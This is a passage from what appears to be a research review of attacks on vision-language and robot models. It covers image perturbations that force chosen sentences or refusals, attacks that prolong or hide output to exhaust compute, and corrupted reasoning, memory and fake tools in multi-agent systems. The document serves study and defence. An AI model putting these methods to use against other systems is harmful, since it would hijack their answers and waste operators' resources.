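| Study | Same claim with different sources or layouts? | True and false claims? | Where is the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessai | Yes, different headings | Neither answer is objectively right | Image |
| Zhang, Qadir and colleagues | Partly, since visibility also changed | False only | Video |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Partly, since the messages also changed | False only | Image and prompt |
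| Bhowal and Mahanta | Yes, different named sources | Not compared by truth | Prompt |
| Lee and colleagues | No | Both | Prompt, or arrows on the image |

There is fairly good evidence that models give more weight to a claim when words attribute it to an authority, though the effect varies a lot between models. The evidence that logos or layouts alone have this effect is weak.

### When following the source is reasonable

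A model that ignored every label would pass a test that used only false labels, but it would be less useful. Radiologists routinely read an image together with the patient's history and earlier reports, which Lee and colleagues note is part of the standard of care.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. The model's own reading of the image is right with probability p, the label is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the odds that the label is right are

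q(1 − p) / [p(1 − q)]

These odds favour the label whenever q is greater than p. If a label is right 90% of the time, a model that classifies skin lesions with only 60% accuracy should follow it, because the odds favour the label by 6 to 1. A model that recognises everyday objects with 99% accuracy should trust its own recognition instead, because the odds against the same label are 11 to 1. By this standard, calling a clock a taxi is a clear mistake, but following the word on a photograph of a mole could be sensible if such words were usually accurate.

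In the chest X-ray results, an accurate preliminary note raised average accuracy from 24% with the image alone to 66%, while a misleading note lowered it to 9%. At those rates, adding notes would improve average accuracy if more than about a quarter of them were accurate. This threshold is low because the models were poor at reading the X-rays, and it would rise as they improved.

When someone has a reason to lie, q should be the reliability of the labels that could have reached this particular image, and an attacker who knows the right answer can reduce it to zero. The user's instructions also matter. The models in *GradeTrap* were explicitly told to ignore the answer key, so its usual reliability was no reason to follow it. An authority cue should count as evidence only if it is more common on true claims than on false ones, and logos and letterheads are easy to copy. If anyone could have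 edited the image, an official look by itself should add almost nothing to a claim's credibility.

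## Controlling the words and length of the answer

An attacker who has the model's weights can adjust an image's pixels until the model is likely to write a chosen sentence, whatever the picture shows. This doesn't require a persuasive label. Similar methods can delay when the model stops writing. These attacks compute their loss mainly on the probabilities of output tokens, and the gradient runs back through the decoder, connector and vision encoder to the image.

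### Making the model write a chosen sentence

To make a model write a fixed sentence, the attacker adjusts the image's pixels to lower the sentence's teacher-forced loss, which falls as each word becomes more likely given the target words before it. Even if this loss is low, the model may not write the sentence when it generates freely.

Bailey, Ong and colleagues introduced such attacks in 2023 under the name image hijacks. Their image perturbations made LLaVA produce the target sentence exactly in 99% of tests. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) applied the idea to more models and goals, using a method called the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA).

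They report that ordinary PGD failed to control LLaVA's wording precisely, so they changed how the attack searches. VMA writes each pixel value as

x′ = low + s(z) · (high − low)

Here low and high are the smallest and largest values the budget allows, and s maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The attack can then change z freely without leaving the budget, so it doesn't need PGD's abrupt clipping step. It also uses Adam, an optimiser that averages gradients over successive steps. PGD's failure is probably not general, since one of the length attacks below uses PGD successfully with a fixed target text.

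Wang and colleagues attacked LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL using combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target sentences. Success rates averaged about 91% and ranged from 78% to 100% depending on the model and prompt. GPT-4o judged whether the target had "manipulated" each response, which is a looser test than an exact match. The rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL are identical on four of the five prompts, perhaps because of a copying error.

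The judge's leniency matters most in a test of whether an attack could make models perform a different task from the one requested, such as captioning an image instead of classifying it. GPT-4o, the judge, classed 81% of Phi-3's answers to unaltered images as hijacked, so the 98% it recorded under attack is an increase of only 17 percentage points.

The results for forced refusals are clearer. On 161 questions that the models almost never refused, a perturbation of 4/255 made them refuse 88% to 97% of the time. When asked for the sum of 9 and 3, Phi-3 apologised and said that answering equations "goes against responsible AI practices". Other models gave different reasons for refusing the same question, which suggests that the attack fixed only the opening words and each model continued in its own way. Controlling the opening words also made models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

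In a privacy test, all four models produced the same biography when shown a perturbed portrait. The wording was identical, so it was almost certainly the attack's target text. The answers therefore revealed nothing the attacker didn't already have, although Wang and colleagues count such answers as privacy breaches.

### Are images easier to manipulate than prompts?

Wang and colleagues also claim that changes to an image distort a model's output more than changes to the prompt do. In their experiment, adding random noise to the image shifted the probabilities of output tokens more than replacing words in the prompt with synonyms did. But image noise and synonym replacement can't be measured on a common scale, so a different amount of either could reverse the result.

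Their theoretical argument compares certified radii. A certified radius is the size of change within which a model's first output token provably stays the same. It applies to a "smoothed" version of the model, which gives whichever answer is most common when random noise disturbs the input. The two radii are

image radius = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

text radius = (1/ω) · max{ ½ ln(p_A/p_B), −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) }

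where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens under noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, σ is the width of the image noise and ω is a setting of the text noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that the image radius is always smaller.

A numerical example contradicts the claim that the image radius is smaller than the text radius. If p_A is 0.8 and p_B is 0.2, the image radius is 0.84σ and the text radius is 0.92/ω. With σ = 0.5 and ω = 1, the image radius is smaller, at 0.42 against 0.92. But with σ = 2 and ω = 1, which the theorem allows, it is larger, at 1.68 against 0.92. The proof does not cover such cases because it takes the limit as p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0, even though it has already restricted p_A to 0.6–0.9 and p_B to 0.1–0.4.

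Even a corrected theorem would guarantee little for real prompts, because it would cover only one token of a smoothed model and only synonym substitutions. A user who rewrites the prompt freely can change the whole answer with a few words.

There is better evidence for a more modest claim, that images are easier to search than text. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so an attacker can use a gradient to improve all of them at once, whereas attacking through text requires trying replacement words. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Consumption Red-Teaming for Large Vision-Language Models*, timed both kinds of search for attacks that prolong a model's output. Optimising an image took 15 to 61 seconds, depending on the model, while optimising text took 1,760 to 6,327 seconds.

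### Target length and access to the model

Longer targets are harder to produce because every token has to be correct. If a model samples its words and gives each target token a probability of 99%, it will write a 10-token target 90% of the time and a 100-token target 37% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer targets are more difficult for VMA. Gao, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they optimised images towards repetitive text. Targets that repeated a single word succeeded in at least 78% of attempts on every model, while targets that repeated a phrase succeeded in 16% to 72%. Phrases are also more varied than single words, so length may not explain the whole difference.

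The attacker also needs gradients from the complete model, not just from its vision encoder, and the results rarely carry over to other models. Wang and colleagues name poor transfer as VMA's main limitation. In *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL to compute perturbations that made it write control tokens until it reached its length limit. The same images never had this effect on five other models, including the 3- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. By contrast, in its largest test, the strongest misrecognition attack, M-Attack-V2, succeeded on more than half of 1,000 image pairs with every commercial model.

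One likely reason is that misrecognition attacks don't need to control the target model's wording. If a perturbation makes several encoders represent a cat, each decoder can describe the cat in its own words. To produce an exact sentence, the perturbation has to make particular tokens more likely than every alternative, at the right step in a particular decoder. Small errors also matter more, because an error in the sentence can lead the model onto a different continuation, while a slightly wrong representation of a cat still produces a description of something like a cat. Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that each model represents its control tokens differently.

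Some of the gap may come from how researchers designed and scored the attacks. Misrecognition attacks use several encoders and random crops to improve transfer, while VMA and Hidden Tail optimise against one model. A misrecognition attack can also count as successful when the model's description only loosely matches the target. A fair comparison would use the same source models, images and budget for both goals.

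### How suppressing one token prolongs an answer

A model ends its answer by writing an end-of-sequence token. At every step, it picks either this token or an ordinary one. If the probability of picking the end-of-sequence token is a constant p, the expected length of the output is 1/p tokens, which is 50 tokens at 2% and 500 at 0.2%.

Services usually stop a model after a maximum number of tokens T, which changes the expected length to

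[1 − (1 − p)ᵀ] / p

With a limit of 512 tokens, the answer still averages 50 tokens when the stopping probability is 2% per token, but only 321 when it is 0.2%. Reducing the probability tenfold therefore makes the answer about 6.4 times as long.

The probability that a model will end its answer varies widely within a sentence. In *LingoLoop Attack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured this probability in answers to 10,000 photographs and grouped the results by the preceding word's part of speech. Models were far more likely to stop after punctuation than after an adjective or a verb ending in "-ing". An attack that tries to lengthen the answer therefore gains most by lowering the probability at the few places where the model might stop.

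The effect also depends on how the model chooses its tokens. If it always picks the most probable one, lowering the end token's probability from 90% to 60% after a full stop changes nothing, but lowering it to 30% prolongs the answer if another token is now more likely. The model must also have something more to write, and the attacks differ mainly in what they make it add.

### From rambling captions to hidden tokens

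In *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024) tried to make models write longer captions. Their loss penalizes the average probability of the end token and includes two terms that make each word less predictable and the decoder's internal states more varied. They ran PGD for 1,000 steps at 8/255 on BLIP, BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, with a limit of 512 tokens. The average output became 7.87 times longer on COCO images and 8.56 times longer on ImageNet images.

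These multiples compare averages over all four models, which differed widely. On COCO, BLIP's captions grew from 10 tokens to 319, nearly 32 times as long, while InstructBLIP's grew from 64 to 140, or 2.2 times. The loss term for unpredictable words was more effective by itself than the term that suppresses the end token. On BLIP-2, whose clean captions averaged 9 tokens, captions reached 140 tokens with the unpredictable-words term alone, 119 with the end-token term alone, and 227 with the full loss.

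LingoLoop makes models repeat themselves instead. It suppresses the end token more strongly after words that often precede a stop. It also shrinks the decoder's internal vectors, because Fu and colleagues had found that these were smaller and less varied in repetitive outputs. They tested InstructBLIP, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-8B at 8/255, with a limit of 1,024 output tokens. On COCO, average output length rose from 67–89 tokens to 554–1,020, depending on the model.

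The attention to grammar explains only a small part of the output's length. In tests on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, lowering the end token's probability equally at every position produced 844 tokens. Weighting the reduction by part of speech raised this to 927, and the full method reached the limit of 1,024. Verbose Images produced 328 tokens on the same photographs, but Fu and colleagues ran it for 300 steps rather than the original 1,000.

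The best-known LingoLoop result, outputs 367 times longer than normal, depends on the token limit. Once a model is in a loop, the length of its output depends mostly on how many tokens the service allows. Fu and colleagues optimised perturbations with a limit of 2,048 tokens and then raised the limit without changing the images. On COCO, the outputs were 30 times longer than those for clean images at 2,048 tokens and 352 times longer at about 32,000. On ImageNet, they were 367 times longer at the higher limit.

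LingoLoop also transfers somewhat to other models, perhaps because prolonging an answer is a less specific goal than dictating it. Perturbations made on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL lengthened the 32-billion-parameter version's output from 195 tokens to 357. But random noise alone lengthened it to 231, so optimisation accounts for only part of the 1.83-fold increase. Fu and colleagues report 23% more words on GPT-4o and 31% more on Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently compared with Verbose Images rather than clean photographs.

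Users easily notice rambling and repetition, so Hidden Tail tries to hide the extra output. It optimises the image to make the model give its normal answer, followed by 1,024 copies of a control token that the software removes before it displays the text. It also lowers the score of the token that ends the output throughout generation. The user sees an ordinary reply after an unusually long wait. Zhang, Wang and colleagues optimised each of ten photographs on 40 questions and tested it on 20 others, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The output reached the limit in 72% of tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 84% on MiMo-VL-7B and 68% on Gemma 3 4B.

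All three parts of the loss were needed. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, suppressing only the end token produced an average of 207 tokens, compared with 80 for clean images and 1,543 for the full attack. The perturbation limit was also large, at 64/255. At 8/255, the success rate was zero on two models and 1% on the third. These limits apply to preprocessed image values, so they aren't directly comparable with limits on raw pixels.

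RECITE, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, lengthens answers by making the model repeat itself rather than by suppressing the end token. It takes the opening of the model's normal answer, up to the first punctuation mark, and repeats either its last word or the whole opening five times. It then optimises the image towards that text, and the model often continues the repetition on its own. The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP families. Repeating the last word raised average output from 34–197 tokens to more than 2,000. These averages seem to include only successful attacks, since LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged exactly 2,048 tokens when the whole opening was repeated, even though that attack worked in only 38% of attempts.

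*Multimodal Resource-Exhaustion Attacks on Vision-Language Models via Joint Pixel-Prompt Optimization* (Ni, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) lets the attacker write the prompt as well as alter the image. Each round adjusts the pixels and then extends the prompt with new phrases from the model's own reply, up to a limit of 200 words. The pixel loss lowers the end token's probability at positions before the answer begins, makes the image and prompt representations less alike, and keeps the decoder's internal state easy to compress. The attack keeps the image-prompt pair that used the most energy, and the researchers then measure it again from scratch.

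Ni and colleagues tested five models with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a limit of 512 tokens. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, latency rose more than 4.6-fold and estimated energy 5.3-fold. On BLIP-2, the increases were 36.6-fold and 32.7-fold. Loops were very rare. A long prompt about visual detail would also lengthen the answer to an unaltered image, so comparing the attack with a short standard prompt exaggerates the effect of the altered pixels. To address this, they used a neutral 200-word prompt and also tested the image and the prompt separately. They concluded that the combination caused the increase. Their main comparison includes Verbose Images but not LingoLoop, which they tested separately because it uses a different method of choosing tokens.

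The joint attack also requires the attacker to submit the request. If the service charges by the token, the attacker pays for the extra output. Hidden Tail needs only an image that other people will later give to the model it targets.

### Tokens, seconds and joules

Time and energy use have to be measured separately from answer length. The table gives average results on clean and attacked inputs for some of the models. These come from COCO, except for RECITE's, which come from ImageNet. The joint attack's figures cover both datasets and are multiples of the clean result. Hardware differs between studies and sometimes within them, so the seconds and joules are comparable only within a row.

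| Attack and model | Token limit | Output tokens | Latency (seconds) | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose Images, BLIP | 512 | 10 → 319 | 0.21 → 5.13 | 9.5 → 407 |
| Verbose Images, InstructBLIP | 512 | 64 → 140 | 2.97 → 6.15 | 152 → 316 |
| LingoLoop, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1,024 | 67 → 1,020 | 2.24 → 32.9 | 430 → 7,091 |
| LingoLoop, InternVL3-8B | 1,024 | 76 → 554 | 1.39 → 9.70 | 379 → 2,772 |
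| Hidden Tail, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2,048 | 80 → 1,543 | 2.72 → 49.4 | not given |
| RECITE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | about 2,048 | 63 → 2,023 | 2.82 → 87.6 | not given |
| RECITE, InstructBLIP-7B | about 2,048 | 39 → 2,030 | 191 → 1,155 | not given |
| Joint attack, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 512 | measured in words | over 4.6× | over 5.3× |
| Joint attack, BLIP-2 | 512 | measured in words | over 36.6× | over 32.7× |

Latency usually rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, because the model runs once for each token. The main exception is RECITE on InstructBLIP, where the output became 52 times longer but took only six times as long. The clean answers took 191 seconds for 39 tokens, so most of that time must have gone to something other than generating them.

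Very long outputs can take more time per token, since each new token attends to all the earlier ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, LLaVA generated 74 tokens in 4.27 seconds for a clean image and 10,000 tokens in 907 seconds for a perturbed one. The second output had 135 times as many tokens but took 212 times as long to generate.

The energy figures are less certain. Ni and colleagues read the graphics processor's power once at the end of each run and multiplied the average reading by the average latency, a procedure taken from Verbose Images. A single reading can misrepresent a short run. For BLIP, the Verbose Images figures imply a power of 45 watts on clean images and 79 watts on attacked ones, which is why energy rose 43-fold while latency rose 24-fold. In RECITE's measurements, processor utilization rose by only 3 to 10 percentage points, so most of the extra energy comes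 from the processor staying busy for longer.

### Output failure or corrupted perception?

An attack that optimises output tokens still changes only pixels, so it might work by changing what the model perceives in the image. Verbose Images provides some evidence for this. The share of objects in BLIP's captions that weren't in the picture rose from 11% to 80%, and attention maps showed the models' focus spreading from the main object across the whole image. But the false objects could be a result of the longer captions rather than their cause. A model that has to keep writing after it has described everything will probably start inventing objects, and one part of the attack's loss directly rewards unpredictable words.

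Hidden Tail is better evidence of a failure in the output stage. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a judging model rated the correctness of the visible answers at 4.33 out of 5, against 4.31 for clean images, even though most outputs ran to the length limit. The model evidently perceived the picture well enough to answer new questions about it but still failed to stop. On Gemma 3, correctness fell from 3.49 to 3.03, so perception may have suffered there. VMA's examples of prolonged answers look similar to those from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL both correctly describing a cat on a blue armchair before repeating digits.

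Adversarial images can also change answers to questions that have nothing to do with the picture. When Fu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name the largest ocean, its answers averaged 18 tokens with clean images and 158 with LingoLoop images. In the example they show, the model correctly named the Pacific and then kept generating text. With a VMA image at 16/255, LLaVA answered that Vint Cerf invented the World Wide Web. Misperceiving a photograph can't explain either answer. The perturbed visual tokens probably acted more like an extra instruction in the prompt, one that needn't correspond to any words or to anything a picture could show.

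Other VMA results are harder to classify. In one test, the attack made models deny that an object was present. For a photograph of a train, LLaVA answered that there was no train and that the image showed a truck on a dirt road. The perturbation may have made the train look like a truck, or LLaVA may have generated the truck description to fit the denial it had just written. Asking a separate question about the same image, such as what vehicle it shows, would help distinguish these explanations.

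Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's attack on Qwen3-VL's output text passed a test of this kind in about 24% of pairs. Optimizing for particular words can therefore change what a model perceives, at least when the words describe a different picture. Changing the model's perception may be the easiest way to make such a description likely. A control token or an endless repetition describes no scene, so changing perception is less useful for producing one.

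## Experiments that disturb one stage at a time

Comparing success rates across the attacks described so far would not show which stage of a VLM is weakest. The studies used different models and aimed for different results, from replacing one image with another to prolonging an answer. They also changed the input in ways that have no common scale, so nobody can say how much pixel noise equals one printed word. Sun and colleagues tested blur and distractors on the same images but had no way to match the strength of the two.

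### Three places to interfere with a robot

Experiments with robots allow a more direct comparison of the stages. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove", and produces numbers that move a robot's arm and gripper. Some VLA models also reason before they act. Researchers can alter the camera image, the reasoning or the movement command, and measure the harm in each case by counting how often the robot still completes its task.

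In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam tested three such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. OpenVLA-OFT doesn't reason, DeepThinkVLA writes a plan, and RD-VLA passes hidden vectors through the same layers 12 times before it acts. The table gives the share of runs in which the robot completed its task.

| Disturbance | OpenVLA-OFT (no reasoning) | DeepThinkVLA (written) | RD-VLA (latent) |
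|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 93.0% | 89.2% |
| Image noise, 0.2 | 89.0% | 92.7% | 14.8% |
| PGD on the image, 4/255 | 35.2% | 75.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD on the image, 8/255 | 18.2% | 49.8% | 0.0% |
| Wrong object in the plan | no plan | 87.0% | no written plan |
| Action noise, 0.1 | 80.5% | 86.7% | 76.2% |
| Action noise, 0.5 | 0.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |

The noise levels are standard deviations. Random image noise ruined RD-VLA's performance but hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT or DeepThinkVLA, and the gap between those two was not statistically significant. PGD separated them clearly, but a weaker attack with a single gradient step at 8/255 reversed their order, with OpenVLA-OFT completing 83.5% of runs and DeepThinkVLA 55.8%. The PGD attack took only ten steps, so a longer one might lower success rates further.

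Only DeepThinkVLA writes a plan that can be altered. When Trinh and colleagues replaced the target object in its plan with a random one, success fell by just 6 points, and shuffling the plan's words did no measurable harm. A robot that followed its plan would have reached for the wrong object in most runs. The small loss therefore shows that the model's actions depend little on the plan, not that its reasoning is robust. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another robustness benchmark, similarly reports that changing the wording of instructions lowered success less than most other changes did, partly because the models relied on the instructions less than expected.

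With noise added to the movement commands, success fell from at least 76% on every model at a noise level of 0.1 to at most 9% at 0.5. Commands run from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 is a quarter of the full range and probably swamps the small movements needed for a grasp. Trinh and colleagues call the drop a sharp cliff, but they tested no levels between 0.1 and 0.5, so the decline could have been steady.

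This disturbance also differs from the output attacks on VLMs because the noise enters after the model has chosen its action. Even a perfect model could only correct the error at a later step. The nearest equivalent for a VLM would be changing words in a finished answer.

### Do extra reasoning loops make it worse?

RD-VLA's loops offer an obvious explanation for its fragility: each pass might enlarge the disturbance a little. Trinh and colleagues tested this by measuring

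amplification = size of the change in the action / size of the change in the image

Under image noise, RD-VLA's amplification was 8.22 times OpenVLA-OFT's. If the 12 loops caused the whole difference and each multiplied the disturbance by the same factor, that factor would be about 1.192, since 1.192¹² ≈ 8.22. Going from 8 loops to 12 should then multiply the amplification by 1.192⁴, or about 2.0.

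The researchers ran RD-VLA with 4, 8 and 12 loops under PGD at 8/255 and measured amplifications of 48.68, 48.70 and 48.96. They conclude that the fragility comes from the encoder and the state the loops settle into, rather than building up from one loop to the next.

The test may have been unable to detect a build-up. In a separate measurement with 12 loops, doubling the PGD budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the average action error by less than 2%, from 1.510 to 1.536, and the robot failed in every run at both budgets. The error seems to have reached a ceiling, and if so, extra loops couldn't have raised it much either. The predicted factor also came from random noise, while the test used PGD. Repeating the test with noise mild enough for RD-VLA to complete some of its tasks would be more informative. Using fewer loops did not prevent the failures, since success under attack was zero with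 4, 8 and 12 loops.

### Size, backbone and an unused plan

The study tests one model for each type of reasoning, and the models differ in many other ways. RD-VLA has 0.5 billion parameters, DeepThinkVLA about 3 billion and OpenVLA-OFT about 7 billion. Trinh and colleagues argue that size can't explain the results because the middle-sized model did best. That shows that robustness doesn't simply increase with size, but RD-VLA could still be fragile because it is so small. RD-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT use vision-language backbones from the same family, so the backbone is a less likely cause of the gap between them. Their training and the components that produce their actions also differ.

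RD-VLA is vulnerable to changes in instructions as well as images. On *LIBERO-Plus* tasks with altered instructions, its success rate fell from 92.5% to 25.4%, while DeepThinkVLA still completed 72.5% of tasks and OpenVLA-OFT 85.0%. Because RD-VLA fails under so many kinds of change, it may simply have learned its tasks less robustly than the other two models.

Switching reasoning on and off within one model avoids these problems. Under image noise, DeepThinkVLA completed 92.7% of runs when it wrote a plan and 91.2% when the plan was empty. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.35), and a further analysis put any effect of the plan within 5 points either way. But noise had lowered DeepThinkVLA's completion rate by only 0.3 points, so reasoning had almost no loss to recover. PGD at 8/255 lowered the rate by 43 points, so the same comparison under PGD would be a much better test. A written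 plan can also be inspected, although the automatic checks the researchers tried did not reliably catch attacks.

### Two benchmarks, two rankings

Two larger robot studies ranked the stages and disagreed about how fragile actions are. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied 17 disturbances to images, instructions, actions and the robot's surroundings, and concluded that actions were the most fragile. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also disturbed the robot's sense of its own joints and position. It tested 22 disturbances at three strengths on seven models, with 13,200 disturbed runs per model, and found actions among the less fragile parts.

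The table compares their results as relative robustness, calculated from task success. The *RobustVLA* column averages that study's results for π0, a widely used VLA model. The π0.5 model is the successor to π0.

| What the researchers disturbed | *RobustVLA*, π0 | *LIBERO-MOR*, π0.5 | *LIBERO-MOR*, average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 46% | 70% | 61% |
| Images | 65% | 58% | 55% |
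| Instructions | 84% | 69% | 56% |
| Surroundings | 78% | 79% | 74% |
| Body sensing | not tested | 67% | 54% |

The choice of disturbances explains part of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues added a constant bias to the robot's movements, which cut π0's success rate to 23.0%. Random errors partly cancel out over many steps, while a constant one accumulates. Chen and colleagues did not test a constant bias. Their action disturbances were noise, dropped commands (which did fairly little harm) and delayed commands (which did more). Their strongest noise was 0.1, below the level at which all three models tested by Trinh and colleagues failed.

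A single disturbance can also change which of a model's inputs rank as most fragile. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5%, even though the original instruction remained. Mainly because of this disturbance, instructions were the model's second most fragile input in *LIBERO-MOR*. Without it, they would have been more robust than every input except the surroundings. The extra clause affected five of the seven models far less.

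Guo and colleagues tried to put noise on a common scale by expressing it as a percentage of each channel's maximum value. π0 failed completely when action noise reached 5%. However, the same percentage can be more severe in one channel than in another. Noise at 5% of a movement range can make a gripper miss a cup that would still be easy to recognise in an image with 5% pixel noise.

Trinh and colleagues used the same version of OpenVLA-OFT as Chen and colleagues and nominally the same action noise (0.05), but the results differed. The model completed 91.5% of runs in the first study and 59.0% in the second.

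The disturbed runs in *LIBERO-MOR* probably have a further problem. Saving camera images as high-quality JPEGs, a change most people wouldn't notice, lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success from 92.5% to 70.0%, and its success never exceeded 70% under any other disturbance, at any strength. π0.5 completed 97.0% of undisturbed runs, 75.5% with one irrelevant object in the scene, and 93.0% with five. Clutter can't explain why one object did more harm than five. Something besides the disturbances may have lowered success in many of these runs, so small differences between stages are hard to trust.

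### Attacks on groups of agents

Some systems divide a task among several models, called agents, that exchange messages. In May 2026, Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, attacked a system that answered questions about photographs using a coordinating agent and six specialists for work such as object detection. Attacks on perception altered the image, the question or both. Attacks on communication corrupted shared memory or left agents waiting for one another. Attacks on reasoning inserted misleading steps into a chain of thought, supplied fake tools or changed an agent's role.

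Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the most fragile layer. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B agents alternated between reasoning and acting, the best reasoning attack turned 78.3% of normally correct answers wrong, compared with 65.0% for the best communication attack and 60.8% for the best perception attack. But when agents planned first and then carried out the plan, a communication attack did best on both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. Its success rate on the smaller model was 71.8%, compared with 69.5% for reasoning.

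The differences between layers were also small compared with the drop in accuracy from any attack. Agents that reviewed their own attempts answered 61.4% of questions correctly without an attack, 33.2% under attacks on perception, 31.4% under attacks on communication and 30.6% under attacks on reasoning.

The attacks were not equally strong. False steps written into an agent's reasoning bypass every earlier chance to notice a problem, whereas an error introduced by editing a photograph can still be caught at any of those points. Fake tools are a doubtful example of a reasoning failure, since an agent can reason well and still receive a false result from a tool. Reasoning attacks spread about as widely as perception attacks, with several agents making consistent errors in 58.4% and 58.8% of failures respectively.

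### Sorting ordinary mistakes

Researchers have also tried to sort the errors VLMs make without any attack into perception and reasoning failures. For *Addressing Overthinking in Large Vision-Language Models via Gated Perception-Reasoning Optimization* (January 2026), Diao, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL on about 790,000 questions, many of them mathematical. GPT-4 then compared each wrong answer with the image, the question and the correct answer, and labelled it a perception or reasoning failure. Perception failures were more than twice as common as reasoning failures.

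They used the labels to train a model that could re-examine the image or reconsider its reasoning while it wrote. Removing the ability to re-examine the image lowered accuracy by 3.4 and 4.4 points on two mathematics benchmarks, and removing the ability to reconsider its reasoning lowered it by 1.7 points on each. These results support the labels to some extent, although the model had been trained with them.

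The labels depend on how accurately GPT-4 reads the images. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the labels can be ambiguous when the two kinds of error are closely linked. *MMErroR* (2026) tests whether models can name the type of error in a chain of thought that contains exactly one error, but a real wrong answer may contain several, and the label may then describe only the first. On small visual puzzles, *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) attributed 86.4% of errors to perception when the model answered in one stage and 59.5% when perception and reasoning were separate stages. Many of the perception errors disappeared with better perception, but others became reasoning errors.

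A perception error can also arise during reasoning. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B became worse at judging claims about an image as its reasoning progressed, until its accuracy was close to chance. A labeller who finds a false visual claim late in the reasoning may blame perception, even though the model had perceived that detail correctly at the start.

Changing what the model receives gives better evidence of which stage causes its errors than labelling its answers does. Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-VL-8B in *See, Think, Use*. On a test of small objects in large photographs, encoding the image with more visual tokens raised accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%, while a chain of thought didn't help. On geometry problems, however, a chain of thought with a vote over five attempts raised accuracy from 54.1% to 72.5%, and replacing the diagram with a correct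 written version raised it only to 75.9%. Perception was therefore not the main limit on the geometry problems.

Ding and colleagues also separated perception errors from failures to use what the model had perceived. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B to count parts of familiar things in edited pictures, such as the legs of an animal with an extra leg. They also asked it to draw a box around each part. In 26.5% of cases, it drew the right number of boxes but still gave the wrong count. Including the model's own boxes in the prompt raised accuracy from 8.1% to 29.8% when the images had more visual tokens. A second model, InternVL3.5-8B, did slightly worse when given its own boxes, which were usually wrong.

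### Designing a fair comparison

To compare stages fairly, researchers should disturb each stage of the same model on the same tasks, and include runs that use the altered software with the disturbance set to zero. Those runs would have shown whether something other than the disturbance was lowering success in *LIBERO-MOR*. Matching the severity of disturbances across stages is harder. For accidents, researchers could choose noise levels that occur equally often in real cameras and motors. For attacks, they could give each attacker the same access and number of attempts. In either case, they should test several strengths, because a ranking at one strength may not hold at another.

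They would then restore one stage at a time and measure

recovery = (accuracy after restoring − accuracy under attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack)

In the earlier test that swapped clean and corrupted reasoning, giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B its clean reasoning produced 89% recovery on MMStar and 50% on V*. These figures overstate the damage to its reasoning if the clean reasoning already contained the answer. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) used a similar method on navigation agents. Replacing the faulty capability's output with the expected output repaired 81% to 97% of failures. The repair rate was highest when the replaced output was a decision, perhaps because little can go wrong after a correct decision.

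Restoring the earliest stage has the opposite problem. A pixel perturbation reaches the decoder only through the visual tokens, so replacing them with clean ones would undo any pixel attack, even one that only prolongs the answer. Researchers therefore have to keep the attacked image in the prompt while adding correct information. They should also ask the model separately what the image shows. The table gives the expected results.

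| Where the failure occurs | Describes the image correctly? | Recovers with a true description? | Recovers with correct reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use of what it perceived | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Output | Yes | No | No |

Real results would be less clear-cut because a perturbation can damage more than one stage. A model may also follow the attacked image rather than the description. To measure how often that happens, researchers could pair the same description with a clean photograph of the attacker's target. If the model also ignores the description when given the clean photograph, its failure to recover under attack is weak evidence about its reasoning or output.

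## Which defences protect which stage

A defence that works at one stage may do nothing at another. An encoder trained to resist pixel noise can stop a model from misclassifying a dog as a cat, but it does not help the model detect a false caption. A defence's value also depends on whether the attacker knows about it and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

### Encoders trained on attacked images

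The most direct way to protect perception is to train the vision encoder on perturbed images until the perturbations stop changing its output much. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with the objective

minimise over φ: average over images x of max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

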